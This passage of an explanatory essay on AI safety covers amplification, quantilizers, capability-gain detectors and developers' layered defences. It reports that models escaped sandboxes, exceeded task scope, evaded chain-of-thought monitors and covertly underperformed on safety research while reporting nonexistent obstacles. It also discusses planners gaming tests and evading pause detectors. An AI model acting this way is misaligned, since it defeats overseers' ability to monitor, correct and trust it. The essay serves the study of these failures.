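Yudkowsky's other main objection concerned the step from the team to the model that imitates it. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but it's hard to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

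A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid it, because it would have exactly the same properties as that person. He found this the most interesting part of Christiano's idea, but argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, yet they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would already have to be extremely capable, and developers would first need some other way to trust it. A slightly imperfect imitation might be safe if it was just a little less clever than the person. But if it was only good enough that people couldn't tell the difference, it could have any harmful side effect that people can't detect.

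They had also discussed training a million different predictors, comparing them and discarding any that proved unfaithful. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or about 38,000 years of human thought. By the time of the exchange, Christiano had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons, and he considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless.

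Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped instead to rely on "informed oversight", in which a smarter overseer looks inside the weaker model to see whether an action has a hidden purpose, and on techniques for finding the situations where a model would behave worst. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if somebody convinced him that either was impossible.

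### Optimizers that nobody asked for

Informed oversight matters because a component may contain a search that its designers never wrote. Training is a search through possible neural networks for one that performs well. If a network performs well because it runs its own search, that inner search may use a different criterion from the one used in training. Participants in the discussion called such a search an "optimization daemon". Yudkowsky usually compares this to evolution, which selected for spreading genes but produced people with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to spread theirs.

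A defender of amplification replied that evolution made no attempt to prevent this, whereas developers can train a model on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes conflict, study the model's reasoning, and use what they learn to set harder tests. He also objected that Yudkowsky's side tended to assume the system in training would be far smarter than its overseer. He argued that developers could use an overseer almost as smart as the model even if amplification failed, and a smarter one if it worked.

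Another argument on the same side was that a daemon has to think about how to subvert the system, so a team could find it by examining those thoughts piece by piece. This works only if the team can read the thoughts, the thoughts are no harder to break into pieces than the work the team is already doing, and the team finds the daemon before it influences their answers. A small gap in ability between overseer and model makes these conditions easier to meet but does not guarantee them. A hidden search can begin without any jump in the model's overall ability, so a developer who only watched the size of the gap could miss it.

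### One more gradient update

Christiano's scheme probably relies on a model not getting much better in a single gradient update, one of the many small adjustments by which a neural network learns. If each update improves the model only slightly, the model after N updates can oversee the model after N + 1.

For a single skill, the assumption seems safe, and developers can test it by measuring the model before and after an update. The commenter who raised the problem of asymmetric games thought the assumption was either too weak or too strong. If it compares skill at the same task before and after an update, it is reasonable, but a gap could still grow between skill at two different tasks. If it compares skill at one task with skill at another, it would rule out such a gap, but keeping updates small doesn't make it true.

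Suppose each update improves a model's ability to hide faults in programs by 1% and its ability to find them by 0.5%. Each update changes little, but after 1,000 updates the first ability has grown about 21,000-fold and the second about 147-fold, so the ratio of the first to the second has grown about 143-fold. Smaller updates would not help if the two abilities kept improving at different rates.

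Most of the designs in this section are asymmetric in this way. Alice constructs arguments while Bob estimates probabilities, a Houdini writes backdoors while a Guard looks for them, and an amplified team has to recognize side effects that the model may be learning to produce. Even two copies of one model in an ordinary debate have different tasks if one defends a true answer and the other a false one. The two sides therefore still need to be tested against each other, even when updates are small.

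## Planners that search less, or stop when they gain capability

Debate and amplification give a strong component an equally strong opponent or overseer. Designers can instead limit the component itself, so that no other component has to match its capability. They can restrict a planner to familiar plans, make it choose less greedily, or have it stop and wait for approval whenever it becomes more capable.

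### Plans close to approved ones

A conservative planner uses only plans that resemble ones people have already approved. Even if it suddenly becomes able to design nanomachines, it still makes a burrito by buying the ingredients and cooking them.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of some concept, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but this also covers −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and covers far less. A list of the four examples covers the least, but a machine that used it could never do anything new. A conservative learner therefore looks for a fairly simple rule that is as narrow as possible.

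With a narrow rule, designers don't have to foresee every danger. If a machine learns the simplest rule that separates five burritos from five other objects, the rule may well allow a poisoned burrito. The designers could add one poisoned with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the machine might then use ricin, and if they ruled that out, radioactive iodine. If the machine learns a narrow rule instead, they only have to show it burritos that happen not to be poisonous.

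Some component has to judge whether a plan is close enough to the approved ones. It must compare the things themselves rather than their appearance, because a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look the same. It must judge the whole plan as well as each step, because a plan to buy ten thousand houses is unusual even if each purchase is ordinary. It must also distinguish the similarities that matter from those that don't. Arbital gives the example of an AI that tries to produce smiles and conservatively gives people heroin instead of inventing a new drug. Giving people heroin is more familiar than filling the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, but it is still terrible.

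One commenter asked whether all this just meant training a classifier to avoid false positives. The reply was that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. The machine then lacks the information to work out what the designers meant, so it has to stay very close to the examples.

If the planner becomes unlimited while the judge stays the same, the result depends on how they work together. A planner that searches all possible plans and submits the best to the judge will find whatever dangerous plan the judge mistakes for an ordinary one. Arbital therefore warns that the conservatism must have no loopholes. A planner that can only combine steps from an approved list is safer because it never searches outside the list. But it can still search for harmful combinations of those steps, and a longer list gives it more of them.

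Arbital suggests two further precautions. The planner could flag unusual steps and ask its users about them, although they may not understand what they are approving. It could also treat a plan as unusual if it is the only conservative plan with some special property that the search was looking for. This criterion is hard to define, since every plan the AI chooses is special at least in that the AI chose it.

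### Choosing at random from the better actions

A quantilizer measures closeness by probability. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarized in advance. Designers start with a base distribution that gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and chooses among those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution includes.

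A quantilizer's random choice makes it safer than an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough. The Alignment Forum entry *soft optimizer* gives the example of an AI whose task is to produce at least one pink car. If the AI accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success, it could choose to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars, since that plan also meets the standard. A quantilizer would be very unlikely to choose that plan, because a person would almost never choose it.

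The cost bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a. An action outside the top fraction has probability 0, and one inside it has its base probability divided by q (or less, if it lies on the boundary). So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

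E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base cost. If a catastrophe costs 1, anything else costs 0, and one base action in a million is catastrophic, the base cost is 0.000001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one catastrophe in 10,000 choices.

The bound does not depend on how well the quantilizer ranks actions, so a better optimizer does not weaken it. Even if the catastrophic actions rank at the very top, they make up only one millionth of the base distribution and so at most one ten-thousandth of the top 1%. The designers don't need to know which actions are catastrophic.

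The next table shows a quantilizer applied to the earlier example in which one plan in a million fooled the grader and was worth −50, while the others were worth between 0 and 10.

| Fraction q | Probability of choosing a plan that fools the grader | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9.4 |
| 0.00001 | 10% | 4.0 |
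| 0.000001 | 100% | −50.0 |

The designers set q, so these figures stay the same however capable the planner becomes. For a single choice, a quantilizer therefore meets the strong version if the expected harm from the base distribution is low enough and the planner can't alter that distribution or the random draw.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when actions can turn out much worse than expected but not much better. A strategy that gives some action a probability above D(a)/q would exceed the bound on expected harm if all the harm lay in that action. An agent that maximizes usefulness minus a penalty for unusual actions usually settles on a single action, so its expected harm may have no useful limit.

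### When ordinary actions are dangerous

A quantilizer can be up to 1/q times as likely to cause a catastrophe as its base distribution, so the base distribution has to be very safe. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer may cause a catastrophe 10% of the time if one base action in 1,000 is catastrophic, and every time if one in 100 is.

A base distribution can also be dangerous even if its average result is good. Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do enormous good and half do equally great harm, in ways nobody can foresee. A person who chooses among them does no net harm on average, but a quantilizer that happens to favor the harmful half loses the benefits that balanced the harm. The formula still holds, but it gives no useful assurance because c counts only the harm, which was enormous from the start. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad,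 only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

Designers would probably have to learn the base distribution from examples of human behaviour, which introduces another component. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to a learned imitation of a trusted person can be much less safe than staying close to the person's actual behaviour. An imitator with limited evidence can't completely rule out strange behaviour, and an optimizer can exploit whatever the imitator leaves open.

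The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. If three models put the probability at 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The paper sums up this rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". The probability left over across all actions is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

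*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) studies an imitator of this kind. It proves that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person acting, it remains unlikely with the imitator acting. The proof assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. This assumption fails if, for example, people are more willing to follow a suggestion when they know it comes from a machine.

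### Many choices in a row

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each choice can cause harm by itself, the expected harm grows in proportion to the number of choices. A quantilizer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each choice has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 choices, compared with 1% for someone who followed the base distribution.

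The bound weakens much faster if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Each choice can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so m separate choices can make a particular sequence up to (1/q)ᵐ times as likely. With q = 0.01, three choices can make a sequence up to a million times as likely. If the base distribution would produce a catastrophic sequence once in a million attempts, the bound on its probability is then 1 and gives no protection.

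An early discussion of quantilizers illustrated this with an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the sequence as a program. Even if q is 0.5, so that each choice at most doubles the probability of buying or selling, the AI can use individually ordinary trades to write any program, including one for a dangerous AI.

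Designers can restore the original bound by applying q once to the whole sequence. If they instead divide a total factor of 100 equally over ten choices, each choice must use a q of about 0.63, since 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. The AI then does little more than avoid the worst third of its options at each step. If the same factor were divided over a thousand choices, the AI would barely differ from the base at each step.

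### Training a limited agent

A quantilizer is easy to approximate for a single answer. A developer can draw 1,000 answers from a language model, rank them, and choose one of the best ten at random. Drawing 1,000 times multiplies the expected number of times an answer appears by 1,000, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single draw. Much smaller values of q need impractically many draws, and this method doesn't solve the problem of repeated choices.

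Developers more often use the KL penalty described earlier. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this penalty discourages a policy from straying far from the reward model's training data. But a KL limit guarantees much less than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. A policy that takes a one-in-a-million action 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of about 1.1. It takes that action a thousand times as often as the quantilizer could, even though its average behaviour looks closer to the original.

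*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that recent training work sometimes omits even this penalty, citing the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tries to make the penalty unnecessary by changing the grader. It trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy trained to get high ones, while still fitting the human comparisons. This could reduce overestimates, but safety would again depend on the policy being unable to exploit the grader.

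Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, so a maximizer learned to lean until it fell over. In another, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, so a maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In a pinball game, a maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. Carey collected recordings of people playing these games and trained networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of the recordings.

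The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, one of those two, so the experiments don't show that quantilizers do best where the guarantee applies. Carey points out that the networks were trained only on samples of human play and only approximated a quantilizer. The results suggest that copying the best recordings may not be worthwhile if this leaves too few to learn from, or if the faulty score ranks the wrong ones highest.

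*Risk-Averse AIs*, a 2026 proposal from Forethought, suggests training AIs to prefer a modest but certain gain to a gamble on a huge one. People could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose the AI's utility from resources x is 1 − e^(−x), which rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1. A payment of 5 gives it a utility of 0.993. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, it will prefer the payment unless it is more than 99.3% sure of success. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training such AIs because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

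This arrangement meets the demand only up to some level of capability, since an AI that was nearly certain to succeed in a rebellion would have little reason to accept. In the discussion at Forethought, a reader worried that the payments would remove the warning people might get from an earlier, failed rebellion. A defender of the proposal answered that an AI could accept payment for evidence of its own misalignment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion. Asked about quantilizers, the same side replied that training one is still an open problem.

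### What the limits cost

A quantilizer's bound limits benefits as well as harm. If a person would find a cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in ten billion. To find it reliably, designers would have to reduce q to about one in a trillion, and the bound would then allow a trillion times the harm expected from a person attempting the task. Quantilizing is therefore most useful when people can already do a task fairly well and the AI only needs to do it somewhat better.

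The essay *when to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion. Quantilizing is better than imitation if some actions are fairly common among people and also much better than average. If people's actions are all about equally useful, quantilizing adds risk for no benefit. The essay also notes that imitation could produce an AI that thinks faster than people, but not one that thinks in better ways.

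However, an AI without limits may be even less useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies AIs that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. It describes a hypothetical coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and tries to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests, and a catastrophic blackout becomes far more likely.

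They then ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent. It must contain roughly the information required to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs in case some outcomes are unattainable. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent needs about a million alternatives. The main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People's values are surely more regular than this, so the real requirement could be much smaller. But Marklund and colleagues consider a case in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the number of alternatives can still be huge.

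Limiting the agent changes the result. They model a limited agent as one that maximizes

λ × (expected score) − KL(P‖P₀)

where P is the agent's distribution over policies, P₀ is an uninformed starting distribution, and λ is the strength of optimization. They prove that even an objective containing very little information can be useful. For some such objective and some positive λ, the agent does better than it would with no information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a suitable limit exists but does not show designers how to find it. They also acknowledge that limits reduce the value an AI can produce, and they regard reducing the risk without this loss as an important open problem.

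An AI that can ask for help could stay cautious only where it needs to. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either needs excessive supervision or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its human mentor could always avoid one. But if the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations and the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple known class, the share of decisions on which it asks for help goes to zero over time, as does its total shortfall compared with the mentor. One version of this result also requires that inputs not be too concentrated on difficult cases. It is unknown whether human judgement is simple enough for the result to apply.

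### Stopping when capability grows

Developers who find a limit too restrictive will want to loosen it as they learn to trust the system. They could loosen it in stages under Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI pause after any capability gain its programmers haven't approved. The proposal requires a detector for these gains, so the design's safety depends on what the detector can measure, how soon it acts, and whether the planner has any reason to evade it.

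Arbital does not specify how to measure a capability gain. Tests measure only the skills that somebody thought to test, and the dangerous skills may be ones nobody imagined. The detector could instead track things that often cause gains, such as more training, more computing power or access to a new tool. These are easier to count and harder for a planner to disguise, but a planner could still improve by thinking of a better method on the same hardware. Developers can rely less on measurement by pausing after every fixed amount of training, whether or not any test shows an improvement.

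The detector also needs to compare each update with the last capability level that people approved, not just with the previous update. Otherwise, a detector that raises an alarm when capability grows by 5% would never respond to a long series of 1% gains. Measured from the approved level, those gains would set off the alarm after the fifth update.

How fast the detector must work depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every T hours and the system stays safe up to m times the approved level, the detector has to detect the gain and stop the system within T × log₂ m hours. If m is 1.5, it has about 14 hours when capability doubles every day, but only 35 seconds when it doubles every minute, which is too short for people to investigate. Designers can remove this time limit by making every action wait until the detector has checked the planner's current capability. This slows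 the system down, but it prevents the planner from acting after a sudden gain until the check is done. The check must also cover anything the planner can affect while planning, such as its own memory or the detector's.

The planner's incentives matter most. A pause delays its task, so it has much the same reason to avoid being paused as to avoid being shut down. An unlimited planner might deliberately do badly on the tests, or move some of its work to a computer that the detector doesn't monitor. A more sensitive detector would still leave the planner with a reason to evade it. The planner has to be indifferent to being paused, or unable to plan around the detector.

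If designers achieve this, the detector's job is much easier because the planner isn't trying to mislead it. If they don't, the detector still offers some protection against a planner that becomes dangerous only after a sudden jump in capability, because the planner may not have prepared a way around it before the jump. The detector offers much less protection against a planner that foresees its own improvement and prepares for it.

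False alarms would be another problem. A detector that checks once an hour and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks would stop the system about 88 times a year. Investigators might start approving restarts without looking closely, and each mistaken approval would raise the baseline from which the detector measures the next gain. They also have to judge abilities they have never seen before, so they need a way to test the paused system without letting it act.

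## The layered defences of AI developers

The companies that train the most capable AI models combine several safety measures rather than relying on any single design described so far. They train a model to behave well, restrict what it can reach, use other AI systems to monitor it, and prepare to stop it. Whether this combination follows the non-adversarial principle depends on which measures the safety argument relies on and how far the developer expects the model to outgrow its safeguards.

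### Three plans

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind in effect rejects the strong version of the demand and accepts the bounded one. It plans for AI systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves much stronger systems for later. It assumes approximately continuous progress, meaning that general capability doesn't jump suddenly when developers add a little more computing power or research effort. It infers from this that its methods only have to withstand the capabilities that could plausibly arise in the next few rounds of scaling up, not an arbitrarily capable AI.

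The plan has two lines of defence against a model with the wrong goals. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using methods such as debate to help people judge its work. They then monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust, so that the model can't do serious harm even if the training failed. Continuous progress gives researchers time to test both lines at each level of capability. But it doesn't keep the gap small by itself, since the model in the earlier example improved in small steps and still learned to hide faults faster than it learned to find them.

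Anthropic puts more weight on what the model wants. Its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic tries to give its models, asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current stage of development. Claude may object openly and may refuse to help, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape their monitoring. Anthropic argues that training is imprecise, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. Anthropic hopes Claude will agree, but wants it to accept oversight even if it doesn't.

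This is directing, and it resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of an AI that consents to its own safeguards. If training gives Claude this attitude, people don't have to stay ahead of Claude, because it isn't trying to get past them. But it is hard to know whether training has done so, because Anthropic has to judge from present tests whether the attitude will last in a model that understands those tests better than the testers do.

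OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about its model GPT-6 Astra, sets a very high standard for alignment and treats the detection and containment of misaligned actions as "a second layer of defense". In September 2026, OpenAI issued guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines make alignment training the first line of defence, followed by containment and monitoring. Yudkowsky recommends the same order.

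Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a different balance for models still in training. At this stage, the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing (running a model in an enclosed environment). Alignment becomes more important once employees, and then customers, use the model.

These accounts are compatible because developers don't have an aligned model until they have trained one. During training, the model may become capable before anyone knows what goals it has learned. Until they know, the safety argument depends on containment, even at a company that would prefer to rely on the model's goals. In July 2026, containment failed during an OpenAI evaluation that depended on it, and the company's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded that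 it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its frontier models without live Internet access and monitors them in most settings.

A developer could shorten the dangerous period by refusing to continue training without evidence about the model's goals. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case suits the bounded version because it applies to a given context, so its writers have to state the conditions under which it holds. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that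 it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### Sorting the measures

A sandbox with no Internet connection is a backstop for a model that isn't looking for a way out, but it opposes a model that is. OpenAI tests its enclosures by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the Internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents in other enclosures. The engineers are deliberately running the search that Yudkowsky worried about, and when it succeeds, they can close the route. These tests support the claim that the enclosure holds against models about as capable as the attackers. They offer little evidence about a much more capable model, and none about a route that an attacker found but didn't report.

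One of OpenAI's training guidelines fits the non-adversarial principle better than any enclosure does. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI recommends withholding this text from the automated graders used in training. If the graders penalized suspicious reasoning, training would become a search for reasoning that looks innocent. Withholding the text avoids starting that search, at least directly. OpenAI also recommends keeping records of what agents do on write-once storage, which is close to the "flight recorder" that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001.

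Instructions can work like a whitelist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated security tasks in which it could attack third parties outside the task's scope but could not reach any real system. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed such a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognized the limits of its task and went past them anyway, but it did so much less often when the researchers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. This supports Yudkowsky's preference for listing what an AI may do rather than what it may not, although a written list restrains only a model that is inclined to follow it.

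The table sorts the main measures by what they do to a misaligned model.

| Measure | Kind | What it assumes about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training Claude to accept oversight (Anthropic) | Directing | The attitude lasts when Claude outgrows its testers |
| Not rewarding models for exploiting their tests (OpenAI) | Directing | Graders recognize most of the exploits |
| Keeping a model's reasoning from its graders (OpenAI) | Limiting, applied to the training process | The reasoning stays a useful guide to behaviour |
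| Stating that anything unlisted is out of scope (AISI's test) | Limiting | The model keeps following the list |
| Restricted access (DeepMind), training without live Internet access (OpenAI) | Opposing | The model can't find a route that the engineers missed |
| Monitoring (DeepMind and OpenAI) | Opposing | The monitors can tell what the model is doing |

Every defence in the table depends on an assumption, but the assumptions fail in different ways. Measures that oppose the model fail when it becomes better at getting round them than their builders are at closing gaps. Directing the model can fail without any such contest, because training may have given it the wrong attitude from the start.

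### Do the safeguards keep pace?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to the bounded version in another way. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of some dangerous capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires such safeguards during development. Astra reached that level for cybersecurity. Other developers have similar rules. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a commitment is the fail-safe version with people as the detector. It works only if their tests reveal the capability in time and the company keeps its word.

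OpenAI has had to make such a stop. A model in training got past its network isolation on 20 September and gained limited Internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off-switch.

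Detection takes longer than stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. With the 35 seconds added, the total is just over an hour, in which an agent acting once per second could take more than 3,600 actions. The September guidelines also recommend pausing an affected run automatically, which would remove the wait for staff.

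OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes this as a requirement that safeguards scale with capabilities. If the defenders improve along with the models they watch, the gap between them could stay small however capable both become. But the models and their monitors have different jobs, so someone has to measure whether they improve together.

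In one such measurement, from OpenAI's tests of Astra, researchers asked models to change their chain of thought in particular ways on more than 13,000 tasks. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this much control over its visible reasoning can leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks involved no written reasoning.

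AISI also found that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. As the newsletter Transformer observes, much of OpenAI's monitoring assumes that a model has to write out its reasoning to do something hard.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol. According to OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, and Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. However, the number of flags also depends on the monitor. If Astra were better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, monitors that rely on that reasoning would raise fewer flags even if its behaviour had not improved.

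OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend only on the chain of thought. Monitors that read a model's internal activity are one candidate.

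The next release continued the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major release, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests, while performing about as well on most alignment evaluations. The model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground because scores are only holding steady on tests that are becoming less trustworthy. On this one safeguard, the gap has widened over several models even though progress was gradual enough to measure.

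### Defence in depth

Developers reply that if one safeguard fails to keep up, the others remain. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that AI safety will need many imperfect layers of defence, as computer security does, and that no brilliant insight will solve it. This is often called the Swiss cheese approach, because a hole in one slice matters only where it lines up with holes in all the others.

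Barak compares this with aviation, where fatal accidents now occur about once in 16 million commercial flights. Engineers reached that rate gradually rather than through one invention, taking about 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre by roughly a factor of 100. He concedes that AI developers don't have 50 years and have no single outcome to track, such as a safe landing. But he expects future AI systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, with no distinct moment at which AGI arrives, so developers can test their safeguards as they go. DeepMind makes the same assumption about the gap.

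The arithmetic of layers is attractive. If each of three safeguards misses a dangerous action 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that some common weakness disables all three at once. The total is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times higher. Doubling the number of layers to six would reduce this only to 1.0%. A common weakness might be a server that all the safeguards use, or a model that understands all of them.

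Barak also argues that detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that the alarm, rather than the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. If an AI simply refuses forbidden requests, someone can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but if the developer investigates suspicious requests, that person has to avoid suspicion every time.

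Barak is discussing human misuse here, but the point applies to a misaligned model too. Let s be the probability that an attempt gets past every layer, and r the probability that a failed attempt leads people to stop the model for good. If the model keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it, it eventually succeeds with probability

s/(s + (1 − s)r)

The table shows this for s = 0.1%.

| Chance that a failed attempt stops the model | Chance that the model eventually succeeds |
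|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 100% |

Layered defences are therefore much stronger when a failed attempt to breach them has consequences. A team that only notes that containment held, which Yudkowsky warned against, has an r close to zero.

The calculation no longer holds if the model can test plans before acting. A planner that understands the safeguards well can try thousands of approaches in its own reasoning, without setting off an alarm, and carry out only the one it expects to work. Its first real attempt may then be almost certain to succeed. Defence in depth forces an opponent to find one plan that works against every layer. It can't meet the strong version, because an unlimited planner will find such a plan if one exists.

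Soares makes a different objection, that surprising failures show how little developers understand. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), describes how OpenAI researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. Telling Astra to be careful widened the difference by half. In most of the original sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

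Marcus Williams, commenting on the results, saw no evidence of strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra finds such tasks dubious but avoids refusing them openly. Soares said of the finding in general that such a surprise means "it's time to back off", not that one or two problems remain before AI can safely improve itself.

Williams's explanation may well be correct, but the result still matters for defence in depth. If a developer uses its own models to test enclosures, monitor other models and do safety research, a disposition to hold back on safety work could weaken all these layers at once. This is the common weakness in the calculation above, and it would make the layers fail together whether or not the model was plotting.

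### Carlsmith's case for tolerating errors

Defence in depth concerns what surrounds a model. Joe Carlsmith argues that the model's motives don't have to be perfect either. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares from the same year. (He was about to start work at Anthropic, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.)

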